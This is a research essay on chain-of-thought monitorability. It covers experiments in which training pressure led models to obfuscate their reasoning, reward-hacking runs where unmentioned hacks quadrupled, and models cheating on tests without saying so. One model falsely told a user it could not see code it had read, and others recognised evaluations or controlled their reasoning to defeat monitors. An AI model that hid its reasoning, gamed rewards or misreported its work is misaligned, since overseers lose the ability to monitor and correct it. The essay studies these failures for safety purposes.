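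More worryingly, the model trained with the penalty from GPT-4.1-mini stopped mentioning the code in its reasoning. Early in training, it wrote that the code gave the answer as 7, but later it just worked through the grid again. It often told the user that it couldn't see the code, although it had read the code in the same turn. Models trained without the penalty didn't do this.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the position paper by Korbak and colleagues, replied to Marks and colleagues with several caveats:

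- The cheating was easy, so the model needed little or no reasoning to do it.
- There was only one task, and the model may have learned tricks specific to it.
- The researchers had designed the penalty to cause obfuscation. They removed the model's actual command before GPT-4.1-mini read the explanation, so the model lost points for describing the cheating and none for doing it.
- Because the task was rigged, the model had to cheat to earn the task reward.
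- The effect wasn't very alarming. The average penalty that the reasoning would have earned fell from about 0.32 to about 0.13, while the success rate fell by 11 points (from 93.8% to 82.6%).

Shah suggested that the drop in success could mean that such rewards make a model less competitive, or that they do reduce the bad behaviour. Marks accepted the caveats but reported a run four times as long, in which the figure for the reasoning fell to 0.05 and the success rate was 87%. This single run is weak evidence that the loss in performance may shrink with more training. Marks also said that the effect was easy to find, since the two penalised phrases were the first they tried.

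Shah's first caveat seems the most important. If a model must write out its reasoning to cheat, leaving out the incriminating steps would make the cheating fail. But reading a number from a file doesn't require written reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that a model may stop mentioning something it didn't need to mention, but not that it can carry out a complicated plan while omitting or encoding its reasoning.

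The model's small size is another limitation. Tomek Korbak, commenting on the same note, expected spillover to shrink in larger models and in models with more reasoning training. A model with 4 billion parameters may hardly distinguish its reasoning from its answer, in which case training one would change the other.

### Two causes and two remedies

The same team then wrote a paper, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. In a post summarising the paper, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) trace spillover to two causes, both visible in the formula for the gradient.

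One cause is that the reasoning and the answer share parameters, which they call parametric spillover.

The other is that the answer depends on the reasoning that precedes it. If the model writes "detector" in its reasoning, it is more likely to repeat the word in its answer and lose points. Reasoning without the word scores higher on average, so training reinforces it. They call this conditional spillover, and it would occur even if separate models wrote the reasoning and the answer.

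To write this down, let T be the reward for completing the task and P the penalty on the output, which is a negative number. Let g_z and g_y be the gradients of the log probabilities of the reasoning and the answer. Ordinary training changes the parameters in the direction

(T + P) · g_z + (T + P) · g_y

The penalty acts on the reasoning directly through the term P · g_z. A remedy called reward targeting deletes this term:

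T · g_z + (T + P) · g_y

The reasoning is now rewarded only for helping with the task. But if one model writes both parts, the penalty on the answer still changes parameters that the reasoning shares. The remedy, called mind and face, is based on a proposal by the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. One model, the mind, writes the reasoning, and another, the face, reads it and writes the answer. Together, the two remedies train the mind only on T, so the penalty never affects it directly.

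The researchers tested the remedies on three tasks and averaged the results over ten training runs for each version.

| Task | Model | Penalised in the output | Effect on the reasoning | Both remedies together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submit an answer that the model can get only from the checking program | Qwen3-8B | The word "verifier", or talk of reading the program | Mentioned reading the program less often | Removed the spillover and kept the reward high |
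| Factor the derivative of a polynomial | Qwen-14B | The derivative written out in full | The written-out derivative disappeared | Restored most of it at the same reward |
| Answer a question using a hint | Qwen3-4B | Mentioning the hint | Mentioned the hint much less often but still used it | Restored the mentions, but the reward fell almost to zero |

The hint task is the clearest example of obfuscation. The researchers chose the correct answers at random, so a model could score well only by using the hint. By not mentioning the hint, the model therefore hid what it was doing.

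In the polynomial task, the researchers had given the model examples of another method, the product rule, which doesn't require writing out the derivative. A model that stops writing it out may have switched methods, and its reasoning could still accurately reflect the method it used. The result shows that a penalty on the answer can change how a model works on a problem, but a monitor wouldn't necessarily lose information about the model's reasoning.

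According to the paper's abstract, the remedies improve monitorability without reducing performance. The post limits this claim to two of the three tasks. In the hint task, each remedy used alone also preserved the mentions of the hint but lowered the reward. This may be because a face that reads about the hint in the reasoning has difficulty not repeating it. If so, the remedies would work worst when the reasoning contains what the company wants to keep out of the answer.

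Drori and colleagues conclude that training on outputs "generally causes feedback spillover" and isn't a viable way to prevent obfuscation. They have good evidence that spillover can happen, since they found it in all three tasks they tried. But the tasks used small models, and two involved behaviour that the model could easily leave unmentioned. They say their results don't contradict earlier findings that models don't seem to obfuscate reasoning they need for the task. They also recommend that developers test for spillover in their largest models. No one has published such a test, so the size of the effect in products like ChatGPT and Claude is unknown. Redwood Research thinks it very plausible that spillover affects OpenAI's models more than the company's accidental grading of their reasoning did.

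None of these experiments trained a model to be polite, but the two causes would apply to politeness too. Losing a few jibes from the reasoning would hardly affect monitoring. A more serious loss would be if a model trained to praise its users stopped writing in its reasoning that a user was wrong. Gemini wrote this in the example from Google's forum. Hiding the reasoning from users prevents neither change, because spillover can happen whether or not users see the reasoning.

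Mind and face would make the filter part of how the model works. A commenter on the research note observed that companies already pass raw reasoning to a second model for summarising, and might go further by having a separate model write the answers. The researchers estimate that this would at most double the computation needed. Their own unoptimised runs took 30% longer, and a smaller face would need less computation. For a company that wants presentable answers and untouched reasoning, mind and face is a more direct solution than a display filter, though it has yet to work reliably even in small models.

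### Silence without a penalty

Reasoning can also be uninformative when nobody has penalised any wording. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained two OpenAI gpt-oss models and one Nvidia Nemotron model with rewards that contradicted the instructions. For example, they told a model to stay within a word limit but rewarded it only when it went over. They also trained a control version of each model with the correct reward.

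A monitor then read the instructions and the reasoning, but not the answer, and judged whether the model was following the instructions or pursuing something else. Yan and Hewitt scored the monitor by multiplying the share of the wrongly rewarded model's responses that it flagged by the share of the control model's responses that it passed. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25. The figures below are averages over the three models.

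| Instruction | What earned the reward | Responses that broke the instruction | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within a word limit | Exceeding it | 100% | 0.32 |
| Score two answers that people liked equally | Favouring Gemini's answer over Claude's | 98% | 0.02 |
| Write a program that passes every test | Passing some tests and failing others | 62% | 0.17 |

On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the responses in which a model cheated. In the word-limit task, the models could write three times the permitted length after reasoning mainly about how to stay within the limit.

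In this experiment the reward depended only on the answer, as OpenAI recommends, and no penalty made the models hide anything. But nothing rewarded them for describing themselves accurately either. Yan and Hewitt suggest that models mostly reason about what the prompt asks while learning to do whatever earns the reward. Exceeding a word limit takes no planning, so the models never had to mention it in their reasoning. Anthropic found much the same when it rewarded models for following misleading hints.

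The results look worse than they would in practice, because a monitor that could see the answers would only need to count the words. Scores on the programming task also varied widely between training runs. The experiment is still a reason not to assume that reasoning is honest just because training put no pressure on it. Leaving the reasoning alone removes one incentive for concealment, but it doesn't make a model mention what it doesn't need to.

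Outcome-based training can also have the opposite effect. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) presents better monitorability as a by-product of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The effect of such training probably depends on whether the reward matches the instructions and whether the model needs its reasoning to earn the reward.

Developers often put pressure on the reasoning for reasons unrelated to users' feelings. Long reasoning is slow and expensive, so they may reward shorter reasoning, which makes the reward depend on the length of z but not its content. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares three such methods on three reasoning models and doesn't find consistent damage to faithfulness or monitorability. It cites an earlier experiment in which a penalty on the number of words had no consistent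 effect on monitorability, but models learned to avoid the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. Another experiment found that a length penalty reduced monitorability in simple tasks. Developers who want reasoning that people can follow therefore have to watch for side effects even from a penalty that ignores content.

Developers could also apply pressure in favour of disclosure. Yan and Hewitt had a language model study responses that had earned different rewards and write a description of what the reward seemed to favour. They then included this description in the prompts during training. The models began to state the real aim in their reasoning, in one case writing that they needed to produce a "buggy solution". The monitor's performance rose by 24 or 42 points on average, depending on the measure. With this method, developers do not need to know in advance how a model will cheat, and they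 do not have to change the reward.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) goes further and trains models to be monitorable, including models whose reasoning had already been compressed or trained against a monitor. This puts direct training pressure on the reasoning. It might repair some of the damage from the earlier training, but a model could also learn to write whatever passes the monitorability test, the same problem OpenAI ran into when it penalised bad thoughts.

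All these methods assume that developers can tell where the reasoning ends and the output begins. Pachocki writes that this is getting harder, because models now mix reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and the use of software tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. In the formula, more and more of what used to be z becomes part of y, so the reward applies to it directly, whatever the company shows users.

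## What released models show about pressure on reasoning

The experiments on penalties and spillover used small models, but the researchers could train the same model twice and change one thing. Companies rarely do this with the models they release. They change the size, data, rewards and tasks all at once from one model to the next, and then choose what to publish. If a new model's reasoning is harder to monitor, even its developer may not know why. Released models are therefore weaker evidence of cause than the experiments, but better evidence of what companies do to reasoning they plan to display. They can also show whether reasoning also gets worse in models whose developers hide it.

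### How DeepSeek made R1 readable

DeepSeek's R1 is the clearest case of a company training a model's reasoning to suit its readers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the company's paper, describes how DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and for keeping reasoning and answer in separate tagged sections. DeepSeek put no other constraint on the reasoning, and the result was the mixture of English and Chinese described earlier, so the company started again for R1, the product.

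DeepSeek's researchers began training R1 with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. R1-Zero attempted each problem several times, and the researchers kept attempts that reached the right answer in a readable form. People rewrote some of these in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more the same way, and people checked the results. R1-Zero had tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, whereas R1 more often writes "I". Guo and colleagues call the motive for this style "primarily product-driven". They acknowledge that it may win "unwarranted trust" from users, and say that it mostly reflects DeepSeek's engineering. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that the make-up of the starting examples remains unknown, so outsiders can't repeat this step exactly.

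The next step was a reward for keeping to one language:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the reasoning

DeepSeek added this to the reward for the answer. It sounds like a gentle nudge, but the training method can make it a strong one. For each question, the model wrote 16 responses, and training compared them with one another:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) ÷ standard deviation of r

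Here rᵢ is the total reward for response i, and Aᵢ determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that response. Suppose all 16 responses are correct, eight of them entirely in English and eight 98% in English. The rewards for correctness cancel out, so Aᵢ is +1 for the first group and −1 for the second. The values would be the same if eight answers were right, eight were wrong, and the language was identical. So on a question that the model always gets right, one non-English word in fifty can affect training as much as a wrong answer does on another question.

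DeepSeek tested this reward on a model with 7 billion parameters, not on R1 itself. Without the reward, the smaller model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the language stayed stable, mathematics scores stayed about the same and programming scores fell slightly. A test on one small model isn't enough to establish how the reward affected R1's scores.

It is tempting to look for the price in DeepSeek's scores for successive versions instead.

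| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after the starting examples | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 2,029 |
| Following instructions | 46.6% | 71.7% | 83.3% |

These scores can't isolate the effect of readable reasoning, because the versions also differed in other ways. The version in the middle column scored much lower than R1-Zero, but it had only imitated examples, while R1-Zero had been through a full course of reinforcement learning. The finished R1 did better than R1-Zero at programming and worse on science, after several further stages that changed much else.

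DeepSeek also scored R1's reasoning, along with its final answers, when training it to be harmless. The grader was a model trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, each labeled "safe" or "unsafe". When training R1 to be helpful, DeepSeek scored only the final answers, to avoid interfering with the reasoning.

That is direct training pressure on reasoning. In the invented bathroom case, such a grader might penalize the ten lines about quantities of gas, even though the answer sensibly tells the user to leave. A model could avoid the penalty by no longer considering the danger, or by considering it without writing it down. The pressure was modest, since DeepSeek used its preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. It is unclear whether R1 learned to leave unsafe thoughts out of its reasoning while still acting on them.

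R1 supports Pachocki's prediction that a company that displays reasoning will end up training it. DeepSeek said it made R1's reasoning conversational for the sake of user experience, though it gave a more general reason, catching harmful content, for scoring harmlessness. But DeepSeek didn't have to train the reasoning in order to display it. It could have had a second model translate and tidy the text, and Anthropic showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning without giving it the usual character training.

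R1's history also affects what we can conclude from some of the evidence about readers. For conversation and other everyday tasks, DeepSeek asked for reasoning that starts from the user's whole situation, including needs the user hasn't stated. The woman in Hubei who cried over R1's thoughts about her desire for approval may well have been responding to a style that DeepSeek had designed. Participants in the experiment by Palod and colleagues also read R1's reasoning. It was raw in that nobody had edited it after R1 wrote it, but DeepSeek had already trained R1 to write in a way that people would like. Reasoning from a model without that training might move or persuade readers less.

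### Direct pressure on reasoning at Google

In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, Cheng (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The figures concern reward hacks, shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task as intended. The run was small and not part of any production model's training, so it doesn't show that Gemini 4 Argon learned to hide anything.

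Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs of hacking are a fair guide to the number of hacks, the figures for every 100 hacks at the start are as follows.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
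| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. A developer who tracked only the wording would have reported an improvement, even though the model hacked more and mentioned it less.

The 61% is also misleading because it exaggerates how much a monitor lost. It counts words rather than hacks, so if the model used to mention a hack three times and now mentions it once, the count falls by two thirds, even though one mention is enough for a monitor. Hacks mentioned in the reasoning fell by only about a tenth on this estimate, and by the end the reasoning still revealed nearly two thirds of all hacks. The pressure made monitoring less effective and did not reduce the hacking.

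Google also had something close to a control, a comparable run in which the thoughts were not visible during training. Hack-related wording stayed roughly constant in that run. This is still a single pair of runs, but it is better evidence than most that developers publish, and it agrees with OpenAI's 2025 result on penalising "bad thoughts". Filtering the reasoning displayed to users would not have changed what was visible in training.

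In report passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. It does use what the monitors find to fix training tasks that encourage cheating. This is the indirect selection that Korbak and colleagues worried about. Mowshowitz thinks such practices have so far been too weak to do meaningful damage, but he lists indirect pressure as one possible reason monitoring is getting harder.

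### Does an audience change the reasoning?

In 2025, Anthropic speculated about a subtler effect, in which models alter or hide their thoughts because they have learned that people will see them. This could happen without a grader that reads the reasoning only if a model knew about its audience, had some reason to write differently, and could do so.

Models may well know that their reasoning could be read. They can at least tell some tests from ordinary work. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) covers an OpenAI study from November in which six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. These figures don't show whether the models expected anyone to read their reasoning. A line that Mowshowitz quotes from Argon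 is closer to evidence of that. Argon considers hijacking a compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, and objects that "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". In this instance the imagined audience was a reason to behave, but Anthropic worried that it could equally become a reason not to write the plan down.

It is harder to see why a model would conceal its reasoning. If the reward ignores the reasoning, training doesn't directly favour text that would please a reader. A model would conceal its reasoning only if doing so served its own aims, or if it copied the guarded way people write when others are watching. Højmark and Newman found thoughts about training in GLM-5.3, which suggests that models can reason along these lines, but those thoughts were visible in its reasoning.

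Early evidence suggested that models have little ability to control their reasoning, which was reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, tested 13 models on a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired a problem from an existing test with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Reinforcement learning on mathematics cut one small model's compliance rate by more than a factor of ten.

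The researchers also told models that someone was monitoring their reasoning. This raised compliance slightly but noticeably, which is weak evidence of an audience effect.

OpenAI's conclusion was sound for the 13 models it tested but too broad as a description of the field. According to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, the 13 comprised eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic that customers can't download and five open-weight models. None came from Google. Cheng later reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning better than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test didn't yet exist.

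OpenAI's finding that models have poor control over their reasoning is also dated. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that newer models can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, which concerned older models. OpenAI had said in March that it didn't know why control was so poor or whether it would stay that way.

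Mowshowitz summarises Google's findings on Argon as showing that its reasoning is readable by default, and that the model can often use that reasoning to defeat monitoring when it has a motive, but does worse on hard tasks when it does so. This is what one would expect if the model needs the written text to solve those tasks. The drop in performance protects monitoring on fewer tasks as models improve, because fewer tasks are hard for them.

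Released models so far give no clear support to Anthropic's speculation that displaying reasoning could teach models to manage it. If it did, the models whose reasoning the public could read should be the best at controlling it, but the evidence points the other way, if anything. R1, whose reasoning DeepSeek showed to users, had the lowest score of the 13 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic launched with its raw reasoning visible, was also among those that scored no higher than 15.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored far higher, and Google had already replaced Gemini's raw reasoning with summaries. However, these are only a handful of models that differ in many other ways, and Anthropic was mostly worried about more capable ones.

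### Decline in models that were never on display

The monitorability of GPT-6 Astra fell even though OpenAI has hidden the raw reasoning of the models it hosts since 2024 and says it is committed to putting no direct pressure on that reasoning. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI as saying that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. The decline suggests that showing reasoning to users is not the main threat to monitorability, because if it were, OpenAI's models should have been among the best protected.

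One likely cause is pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. A better network can work out more between one token and the next, so it needs to write less. For example, an older model might need to write four lines to calculate a late fee, while a newer one writes only the total. Guan, Wang and colleagues had warned in *Monitoring Monitorability* that continued scaling might have this effect.

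No display policy would remove this cause. A filter can't restore steps that the model never wrote, and pretraining happens before the model has users whose approval could shape its reasoning.

The institute's December report also found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes a practical consequence that the institute's researchers saw in July, after running five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each. All five cheated, often without reasoning about it in writing. Some wrote almost nothing for the step where they cheated, because models determine how much reasoning each action gets. The institute doesn't think they were trying to deceive anyone, but a monitor that depends on written reasoning would still miss such a step.

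Cost is another reason, unrelated to readers, that developers put pressure on reasoning, because shorter reasoning is cheaper to run. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, training for brevity mostly made the reasoning less faithful, as measured by how well it predicted the model's answers to related questions. But the reasoning still usually revealed when something planted in the prompt had influenced the answer. Where it stopped doing so, the damage depended on how much the training had shortened the reasoning, not on its final length. A model whose reasoning was cut from 8,000 tokens to 2,000 is therefore more of a concern than one that always used 2,000.

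More text doesn't always help the overseer either. In a simulated security test by the UK institute, reported by Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't include the number of records or an explanation. The institute suspects that models from one family share blind spots, and OpenAI had temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI's models to process the raw text. The monitor may also have been persuaded by a plausible rationale, as people were by explanations in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Other published tests have found that reading the reasoning helps, so this result raises doubts about particular monitors but doesn't justify ignoring the reasoning.

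If better pretraining is eroding monitorability, developers can't preserve it just by avoiding pressure on the reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* argues for training it deliberately, with most of the effort on the least informative reasoning. The method improved monitors' predictions on three safety benchmarks, even for models whose reasoning had not been damaged first. It also puts direct pressure on reasoning, but the incentive differs from the one in Google's run, where a model could gain by not mentioning a shortcut. Here, the model is rewarded for reasoning that helps a monitor predict its behaviour, so leaving out a shortcut lowers the reward. However, developers can give this reward reliably only when they already know what the model did.
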